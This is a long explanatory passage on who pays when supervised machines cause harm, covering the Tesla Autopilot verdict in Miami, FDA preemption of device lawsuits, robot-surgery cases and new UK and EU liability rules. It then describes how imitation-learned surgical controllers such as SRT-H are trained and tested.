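A recall can make machines already in use safer, but it does not compensate the people they have hurt. Those people or their families have to bring a claim, and if somebody was supervising the machine, they can usually sue the supervisor, the manufacturer or both. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the blame for a death to a driver who was reaching for a dropped phone and 33% to Tesla, whose software was steering the car. The verdict still left Tesla owing $243 million.

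### Grounds for a claim

An injured person can sue the supervisor for negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. The court compares the supervisor's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position, such as a competent surgeon using the same robot. A reasonable driver keeps watching the road even while the car steers. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for long, but the standard makes little allowance for this, so a driver who looks away is still negligent.

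Claims against a manufacturer usually fall under product liability. In most American states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. Some defects affect a single badly made unit, but the harder disputes concern design defects, which affect every unit. Florida courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

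A manufacturer can also be liable for failure to warn if it says too little about a danger that users would not recognise. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that sells a prescription drug or device generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's case and can weigh the risks. The doctrine works reasonably well for a bone mill, which the surgeon both chooses and supervises. It works poorly for an insulin pump, because the doctor is not there when the pump gives the wrong dose. The patient supervises the pump and so most needs the warning.

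### How federal permission can block a lawsuit

Preemption is the rule that federal law can bar a claim brought under state law. The 1976 law that gave the FDA its power over medical devices also forbids states to set safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury can in effect set such a requirement, because a company that keeps losing cases over a design has to change it or keep paying damages. Whether the law blocks a patient's claim therefore depends on whether the FDA has set specific requirements for the device.

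Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared its wire to the heart as equivalent to an older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that such a review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and that it tested for equivalence, not safety. Lohr could sue over the pacemaker's design because the FDA had not required it to take any particular form. Five of the nine justices also let her sue over how Medtronic had made and labelled it.

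The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation to widen it. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and its maker needed the agency's permission for any design or label change that affected safety. The Court held, eight to one, that a state jury could not require a different design or warning. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, for instance that the company departed from the FDA-approved design. These claims are hard to write because patients need to know what the company did wrong before they can see its files.

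The Supreme Court has not ruled on devices authorised by De Novo, and lower courts have seldom had to. Lawyers can argue from both precedents. In a De Novo review, the FDA judges the device's own safety, as it does in premarket approval, but it then writes special controls that mostly set out what the maker must test and disclose, and it leaves the design open. *Papike v. Tambrands*, a 1997 federal appeals court decision, suggests a middle course. The FDA prescribes a specific warning about toxic shock syndrome on tampons, and the court held that a woman could not sue on the ground that the warning should have been different. By that reasoning, a special control that dictates a warning would block claims about that warning, while claims about the design would usually survive.

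A patient's rights can therefore depend on the device's regulatory history. Someone injured by the MiniMed 670G, which had premarket approval, has far fewer grounds to sue than someone injured by Control-IQ, which was authorized through the De Novo pathway and does more by itself.

This matters for autonomous surgical robots, since the FDA has told developers that an autonomous function may push a device onto the stricter route. Patients would then get better evidence before the robot went on sale but a weaker legal claim if it hurt them. Defenders of *Riegel* think this is a fair exchange, arguing that the FDA considers everyone who might benefit from a device, while a jury sees only the person it injured. That argument is strongest for harms that showed up in the trials and weaker for rare ones, because a trial of a few hundred patients could easily miss a fault that harms one in a thousand.

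Preemption also protects only the manufacturer. A patient injured by an approved robot could still sue the surgeon for negligence, even if the mistake began in the software.

Carmakers have less of this protection. Federal standards have occasionally blocked lawsuits, but NHTSA has written none for systems that steer while the driver supervises, so Tesla could not argue that it had only followed federal requirements.

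### Patients against robot makers

Most surgical robots reached the market by clearance, so federal law largely allows these claims. Patients more often lose for lack of proof. Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania in 2005. The da Vinci robot showed error messages, the team could not get it working, and the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. Mracek later suffered bleeding, pain and erectile dysfunction, and sued Intuitive, the robot's maker. Everyone agreed the robot had malfunctioned. But Mracek had no expert witness to say what was wrong with it or to connect the fault to his injuries, which can also follow a successful prostate operation. The trial court ruled for Intuitive without a trial in 2009, and a federal appeals court agreed the following year.

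Requiring expert testimony is reasonable, since jurors cannot work out for themselves how a robot fails, but it is expensive. An expert needs the machine's logs and the maker's documents, and may cost more than the compensation for a modest injury. The rule therefore screens out valid small claims as well as bad ones.

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* concerned a manufacturer's duty to warn. In 2008 a urologist at a hospital in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot, the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague overseeing it. Intuitive, the robot's maker, had advised surgeons to begin with easy cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor was obese and had had such surgery. The surgeon tore his rectum and switched to open surgery, and Taylor had severe complications and died four years later. The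 surgeon and the hospital settled. The trial judge declined to tell the jurors that Intuitive owed the hospital a separate warning, and the jury cleared the company.

In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the learned intermediary doctrine did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The decision binds courts only in Washington, but its reasoning would apply to any machine whose safety depends on who supervises it. A surgeon can judge whether a patient is suitable, but only the hospital can require the surgeon to do more supervised operations first. A maker that tells only the surgeon how much practice the robot takes is relying on the person with the strongest interest in starting to use it.

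German hospitals used Robodoc, a bone-milling robot, on thousands of hips from the mid-1990s, and many patients later complained of muscle and nerve damage. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a patient with nerve damage who had sued over what the doctors had disclosed. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. These doctors had not, but the claim failed because they had warned of nerve damage, which is also a risk of ordinary hip replacement.

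The two patients who had strokes after operations with TruDi will find it harder than Mracek did to prove their case. TruDi came to market by clearance, so preemption is unlikely to block their claims. But they will have to show that the displayed position was wrong at the critical moment, and that this error, rather than something the surgeon did, caused the injury. If they also blame the machine learning, they will have to separate its effect from the rest of the software's.

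### A crash on Card Sound Road

Lawsuits over Tesla's driver assistance seldom reach a jury because courts often dismiss them or the company settles (Fortune, 2025). Tesla won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. *Benavides v. Tesla* was different because the victims were bystanders.

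Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts of the crash in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to the Florida Keys in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

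The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. The car was travelling at 62 mph and covered about 46 metres in that time, but hard braking takes about 55 metres, so even a driver who braked the instant the alert appeared would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. But McGee admitted that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had also shown a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

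The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In about three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times (each a "strikeout") for ignoring its attention warnings. McGee would restore it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the day of the crash, McGee already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another, and Tesla's systems had recorded all of this.

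McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was the driver's job, but also testified to believing that Autopilot would not hit a parked car. A driver can hold both beliefs at once, which illustrates the supervision problem well.

Bloom dismissed the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had misrepresented what it could do. The misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bloom let the claims for design defect and failure to warn go to trial. Tesla had argued that nobody needs a warning about driving without looking because the danger is obvious. Bloom thought the jury had to consider instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and Tesla's own publicity made that doubtful. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car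 could drive itself.

The jurors set total compensation at about $129 million. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed 33%, or about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million goes to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiffs. On 20 February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

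### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, is before the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs filed their answer in September (Curley 2026: *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again urged the judges to throw out the verdict (Curley 2026: *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

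In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee was speeding, ignored the warnings and had a foot on the accelerator. Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, takes this further. The plaintiffs wanted a lock that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. None of these was standard in 2019, and braking for things outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause collisions from behind. The plaintiffs say only that cars with Autopilot need these features, so a maker could escape liability by leaving Autopilot out. The Chamber thinks that rule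 would discourage manufacturers from offering new safety technology.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that a company that invites people to rely on a machine has to design for the carelessness that reliance produces. Tesla knew that some drivers stopped paying attention, because it was counting the strikeouts. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Cadillac was already selling a system, Super Cruise, that worked only on approved roads. The plaintiffs can also use this argument to answer the Chamber's point about leaving Autopilot out, because a car without automatic steering does not encourage its driver to look away and so doesn't need to guard against that.

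The plaintiffs have the better case on the road restriction and on driver monitoring. They need only one reasonable alternative, and Super Cruise had both the road restriction and a camera watching the driver, though Tesla is right that nobody sold a car with all three features in 2019. The braking theory is much weaker, since no maker offered such a system. The Chamber also argues that driver assistance saves lives. Emergency braking does prevent crashes, but IIHS found no added safety benefit from partial automation.

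Causation is a bigger difficulty for the plaintiffs. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for the phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. Statisticians have a way of putting this question. If drivers do something dangerous R times as often with the automation on, the chance that the automation accounts for any one such event is roughly

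1 − 1/R

If R is 1.2, the chance is about 17%. It passes 50%, the usual "more likely than not" standard, only when R is above 2. Cummings had no study that gave R for Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects. The Boston study found more distraction with the automation on in every group of drivers, but it covered Volvos, not Teslas, and counted all kinds of distraction together. A jury can also use evidence about the individual driver, and McGee's 23 strikeouts and stated trust in the car are fairly good evidence. Bloom ruled that a defect need only be a substantial cause, not the only one, and that the plaintiffs did not have to exclude every other possibility.

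Tesla's strongest argument is against the punitive damages. Florida allows them against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected them in a case over another Autopilot death, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, adds that the jury put most of the fault on someone else. Bloom distinguished *Banner*, reasoning that these plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

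The size of the award is a separate dispute. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, and Tesla says it should apply to Tesla's own share. The Chamber gives an example in support: if the full sum counts, a defendant only 1% at fault for a $1 million injury could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punishment. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punishment for each dollar of compensation here. These are the sums at stake if the finding of liability stands:

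| Ruling on punitive damages | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |

The Chamber's example is persuasive, and a cut to $127.7 million would not be surprising. Tesla would still pay more than twice the $60 million for which it could reportedly have settled before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

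### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for an accident, even with little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the confusing information their instruments gave them.

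In two American criminal cases, prosecutors charged the person supervising the machine but not the company that developed it. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's supervisor had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had managed safety badly and done too little to check that its operators were watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. The supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In California, a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people also received probation, and prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

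Civil cases fit the crumple zone idea less well, because an injured person has good reason to sue the manufacturer and not only the nearest human. A driver's insurance will rarely cover tens of millions of dollars, while Tesla can pay. The Miami jury assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, which is consistent with a crumple zone, but it also ordered Tesla to pay. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash and agreed not to blame the pilots.

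The outcome depends a good deal on whether the supervisor is also the victim. Marquette Law School notes that in the earlier Autopilot cases the person suing was usually the driver or a relative of the driver, so the driver's carelessness counted against the claim. Since 2023 Florida has barred anyone who is more than 50% at fault for their own injuries from recovering damages. If McGee had been the one injured, in a crash covered by that rule and with the same 67% share of the fault, Tesla would have owed McGee nothing. People with insulin pumps are always in this position, since they both supervise the machine and suffer its errors.

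Elish's idea therefore holds best when prosecutors must choose whom to charge, when the supervisor is the one who gets hurt, and when preemption shields the manufacturer. It holds less well when a bystander sues a rich company. It is also limited as a moral argument, because some supervisors are at fault. McGee had 11 seconds to see the junction and had ignored dozens of warnings. Drivers whose cars gave them half a second on a curve are much closer to what Elish had in mind.

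### Deciding in advance who is responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who has immunity from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving that occur while the car is driving itself. If the car signals that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

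Under the Act, a car that needs a person to watch it is not self-driving, so the driver keeps all the ordinary duties, as McGee did. The British scheme's only new protection for that driver is a marketing rule, which will make it an offence for companies to promote driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can safely drive itself. British victims of a crash like the one on Card Sound Road would depend less on suing the manufacturer, because drivers in Britain must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to others. The driver's insurer would pay the victims, and the manufacturer would pay only if the insurer pursued it.

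The European Union has concentrated on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still govern a bone mill sold that November. The directive makes clear that software, including AI software, is a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects introduced later by updates under their control. As before, the injured person must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness.

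The new directive makes that proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a person who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have it presumed, and the manufacturer may then rebut the presumption. A patient in Mracek's position would have a better chance of getting the robot's logs, and could ask the court to presume a defect or causal link that the logs did not prove. The patient would still need some evidence that the failure had led to the injuries.

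The directive also treats the supervisor's fault differently. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and may then claim a contribution from the other person. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed $129 million in compensation in the Miami case instead of $42.6 million, although European courts award far smaller sums for such injuries and most do not award punitive damages. The manufacturer, rather than the victim, bears the risk that a surgeon or driver cannot pay. A court may still reduce a patient's compensation if the patient's own lapse contributed to the injury.

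Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, and depends on judges being willing to interpret existing law to match it. The Commission also proposed a companion law to help people bring negligence claims involving AI, but dropped it in 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against surgeons and drivers.

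### What lawsuits change and what settlements hide

Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers disagree about whether liability makes products safer. The Chamber calls the Miami verdict an "innovation tax". An association of plaintiffs' attorneys told the appeals court that liability gives companies a reason to build better products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Neither side can cite much evidence about semi-autonomous machines, because there have been few verdicts and regulators were often acting at the same time, which makes the effect of liability hard to separate.

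The clearest design change to Autopilot came from a regulator. After an investigation by NHTSA, Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 that updated the software. Cummings thought the update would probably have prevented the Card Sound Road crash, because it would probably have suspended a driver with McGee's record from using Autopilot. The recall came more than four years after Benavides Leon died, but before her family's lawsuit reached trial.

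Regulators can also influence the courts. The NTSB cannot make Tesla follow its recommendations, and Tesla had not answered the one from 2017. Eight years later, Judge Bloom cited the recommendation as evidence that Tesla had known of the danger when she let the jury consider punitive damages. Ignoring a recommendation may carry no penalty at first but increase the damages a company pays later. Tesla disputes how much weight the NTSB evidence still had by the end of the trial.

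Liability has a clearer effect on labels and marketing. *Taylor* gives robot makers a reason to write to hospitals, as well as surgeons, about training. In the Tesla case, the warnings in the owner's manual protected the company less than it hoped, partly because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been telling the public something else. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Tesla says the jury should not have heard such forecasts because they were about future cars. A company that wants its warnings to protect it in court has to keep its advertising consistent with them, which a regulator would also want.

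Insurers pass the cost on to makers through premiums, which depend on what the insurer expects to pay. An insurer can therefore ask for driver monitoring or surgeon training, much as a regulator can, without first proving a defect. Insurers prefer losses they can predict, which may be why the main American association of home, car and business insurers joined the Chamber's brief.

Companies can also try to change the law. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back.

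Deciding who pays depends on finding out what happened. The Miami trial put on record that the car had detected the Tahoe, that Autopilot was operating outside its intended conditions, and how often the driver had struck out. Companies can keep much of that detail confidential in the crash reports they send to NHTSA. In the Miami case, according to Electrek, Tesla denied having some of the crash data, an outside researcher recovered it, and the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025. In a motion two months earlier, Tesla had pointed out that the court had found no bad faith in how the company handled the data.

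A confidential settlement usually keeps such evidence from the public. The family of Walter Huang, who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California, settled on the eve of trial for an undisclosed sum. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck* describes the case of Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine at 70 mph in California about 12 minutes after Autopilot came on. The judge had allowed the case to go forward before the parties settled on secret terms. Kang (2026) apparently reported the same settlement on 31 August in *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

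Families have good reasons to accept confidential settlements. They get the money sooner, avoid the cost of experts, and can't lose the money on appeal, whereas the Miami plaintiffs were still fighting over theirs more than seven years after the crash. But secrecy forces the next family's lawyers to start again and denies engineers at other companies a chance to learn from the case. Florida law forbids courts to conceal information about a public hazard and makes agreements to conceal it unenforceable. A similar law could require disclosure of the technical facts while leaving the sum private.

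Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported on 1 July that Tesla had also quietly settled a lawsuit over its newer system, FSD. The case arose from a fatal 2023 crash that helped prompt NHTSA's investigation into poor visibility. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla about warning times. A trial could have answered those questions publicly, at least for that crash.

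## Learned controllers and how their behaviour is limited

A learned controller has no rules to read, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to rely on its training recordings, tests, and the limits engineers built around it. In surgery these controllers are still experimental. They have clipped and cut pig organs in the laboratory and, in research published in September 2026, cut off the appendixes of live rabbits.

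### How a controller learns from a surgeon

Most of these controllers learn by imitation. A person does the task many times with a robot while a computer records the camera images and the positions of the instruments. Engineers turn the recordings into thousands of examples, each pairing the images at one moment with the movements the person made next. They then train a neural network until the movements it predicts from each set of images are close to the ones the person made. In use, the robot carries out the predicted movements, the cameras take new images, and the network predicts again.

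The best-known learned surgical controller is SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and its training data are public. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident but not clinicians themselves, used a da Vinci research robot on 34 pig gallbladders. They recorded the phase of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips the gallbladder's duct and artery and then cuts both, and divided it into 17 tasks. To reuse each organ many times, they worked with clips that did not lock and closed the scissors only partway until the last take. They collected about 20 hours of data, with 13,188 ordinary demonstrations. One assistant recorded 12,303 of these, so the network learned mostly from one person's demonstrations.

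Such data are scarce because researchers normally cannot get the movement records of hospitals' robots. Plastic models are easier to work with, but a controller trained only on them can fail when the tissue looks different. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added ordinary surgical videos to the training data and estimated the tool movements from the images. The estimates were off by 6 to 10 mm on average, yet the controllers trained with them did substantially better on real tissue.

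### Why small errors accumulate

Suppose the network puts a tool one millimetre too far to the left. The next image differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next prediction is slightly worse, and the tool drifts further. Watt's governor counteracts any error in speed because its formula contains the error, but an imitating network corrects an error reliably only if the recordings include people correcting similar ones.

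Let ε be the chance that the network goes wrong at any one step of a task with T steps. If the robot always recovers by the next step, the expected number of bad steps is

εT

If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number is roughly

εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With ε = 1 in 10,000 and 600 steps (20 seconds at 30 steps a second), the first formula gives 0.06 bad steps and the second gives 18. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

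Many networks also predict a second or two of movement at a time, and the robot carries out part of that sequence without using new images, so if the tissue slips, the arm continues as planned. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the network predict each sequence twice from slightly different random starting points. Where the two predictions diverged, the robot stopped following them and took new images. On a soft model, success in handling tissue rose from 55% to 80% of 20 trials, and success in handling a needle rose from 55% to 60%, a difference of one trial.

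Looking at the scene more often can make a controller more dangerous. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that carried out either three movements per prediction or only one. With one, the share of runs in which an instrument strained more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the body rose from 19% to 69%. One possible reason is that successive predictions do not join smoothly, so a robot that constantly switches between them moves in jerks.

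### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, dealt with accumulating errors by splitting the controller into two networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper network takes the five latest images from the camera inside the operating area every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also signals whether something needs correcting and, if so, picks one of 18 kinds of corrective movement, such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower network receives either the instruction or the correction, together with the camera images, and produces about two seconds of arm movement.

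The networks learned from recordings that included recoveries from errors. According to the team's *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the assistants deliberately put the robot in bad positions, such as with the grippers misaligned, and then recorded how to get out of them. The data set contains 5,155 of these recoveries.

In tests, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. Nobody had to intervene, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per organ. In a separate comparison, it moved less than an expert surgeon and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer.

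Recovery matters because every task in the sequence must succeed. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 95% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷). With one retry for each failed task, that would rise to 96%. The upper network chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but it chose again three seconds later, so a poor choice usually delayed the operation without causing it to fail.

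The organs were on a bench, where they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Before recording, the assistants did some of the hardest work by hand, exposing the duct and the artery. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because the two tubes crossed or branched unusually, and the test organs probably went through a similar selection. In patients, unusual anatomy is one of the reasons surgeons sometimes cut the wrong duct, which is among the most feared errors in this operation. A controller given an instruction about the "left tube" relies on someone having checked that it is the correct one to cut.

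Instructions in words let a supervisor see what the robot is about to attempt and correct it by speaking. But they don't control the movement exactly, and nobody can prove that the lower network will always follow them. Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer behind the project, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could stop it and finish by hand.

### STAR, which planned its stitches

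Krieger's group had already operated on living animals with an earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which relied much more on written rules. STAR sews two ends of intestine together. In January 2022 the group reported that STAR had done this by keyhole surgery on a live pig under human supervision, according to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*.

*At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Markers that glow in near-infrared light show the robot where the tissue is, and a neural network helps to track it. Software then plans possible paths for the stitches. The surgeon picks one, changes it if necessary, and starts the robot, which times its movements to the pig's breathing and uses a force sensor to keep the thread at the right tension. The results in pigs were comparable to those of manual keyhole surgery.

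STAR therefore had a learned part too, but the part that decided where the needle went was mostly programmed, so a reviewer could find out how it spaced the stitches. This approach required special markers, a special camera and a carefully prepared scene. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that Krieger compared STAR to teaching a robot to drive along a mapped route, and SRT-H to teaching it to navigate any road. The comparison somewhat overstates SRT-H's advantage, because STAR operated on a live, breathing animal and SRT-H on a removed organ.

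### Learned controllers in live animals

In 2026, Yee and colleagues in Seoul tested imitation learning in live animals. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments so that they could record demonstrations without a robot. The surgeon operated on four rabbits, producing 849 usable recordings totalling 135 minutes. The team trained a network on these recordings and used it to control two general-purpose robot arms in four other rabbits, all on one day.

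The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, signalled each phase of the operation to the network by keypress, and could take over at any moment. In three of the four rabbits, the network grasped and lifted the appendix, brought in the second instrument and cut through the tissue with electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm started in an awkward position and a programmed joint limit stopped it before the network could act, so the surgeon did the operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week without visible problems.

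The keypress was necessary because the network meant to recognise the phase from the camera images agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The images from the camera used on the day looked too different from the training images. In the live animals, the system failed at deciding what to do next, which SRT-H's upper network had done well on the bench.

The team also found that a standard test of learned controllers can mislead. Engineers usually keep some recordings out of the training data and measure how closely the network's predictions match them. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation. As they let more of the network adapt to the surgical data, its error on the held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of dangerous runs rose from 6% to 69%. Recordings contain almost only situations a competent person gets into, so testing against them reveals little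 about what the network will do after its own mistakes.

Earlier training on dead rabbits improved the predictions when live recordings were scarce, but made almost no difference when all 849 live recordings were used. This is one reason to be cautious about what SRT-H's results on removed organs imply for a living patient.

Training can also start in simulation. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which another group trained controllers this way using reinforcement learning, where the network tries movements and receives a score instead of copying a person. Those controllers held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, but did not use electric current.

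### What learned controllers have done in patients

Nobody appears to have published a case in which a learned controller cut, clipped or sewed tissue inside a patient. Yee and colleagues believe they were the first to let a learned controller use electrosurgery in any living animal. The robots that remove tissue from patients by themselves follow a plan. Khanna and colleagues give the example of AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue. The surgeon sets the angle, depth and outline of the cut beforehand, and the robot cannot go outside them.

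A learned controller has dosed insulin in people, though only briefly. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to copy an existing programmed controller, and in a trial published in 2024, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for about 20 hours. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Copying a program is much easier than copying a surgeon, because researchers can use the program to get the right answer for any situation they invent, including dangerous ones.

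Hospitals already use cleared devices with learned parts, but those parts help the surgeon to see. Moon Surgical's Maestro, for example, moves the camera, and Medtronic's Touch Surgery Aide marks where an instrument left the camera's view so the surgeon can find it again. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes camera control and tissue exposure as natural places to start, because they relieve the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement.

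The same reasoning supports using learned controllers for tasks that human assistants now do. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested learned robots that handle the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that this is feasible. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that pulls aside tissue hiding the target in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, using tissue removed from the body.

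The autonomous stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding are a more ambitious goal. They would take over thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter through the arteries to the brain and pulls out the clot. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, and many hospitals have no such specialist, so a robot could spare the patient a transfer that takes an hour or more. The argument for autonomy is stronger here than for most operations because the alternative is often a delay rather than a better surgeon. The robots have not yet been shown to work in patients.

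### Learned driving under supervision

Learned controllers already steer cars on public roads. Tesla said in its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving system that one neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities. The method resembles the surgical one but uses far more data. Drivers can also supply the equivalent of SRT-H's recovery recordings without staging, since every takeover marks a moment when a person thought the car was going wrong.

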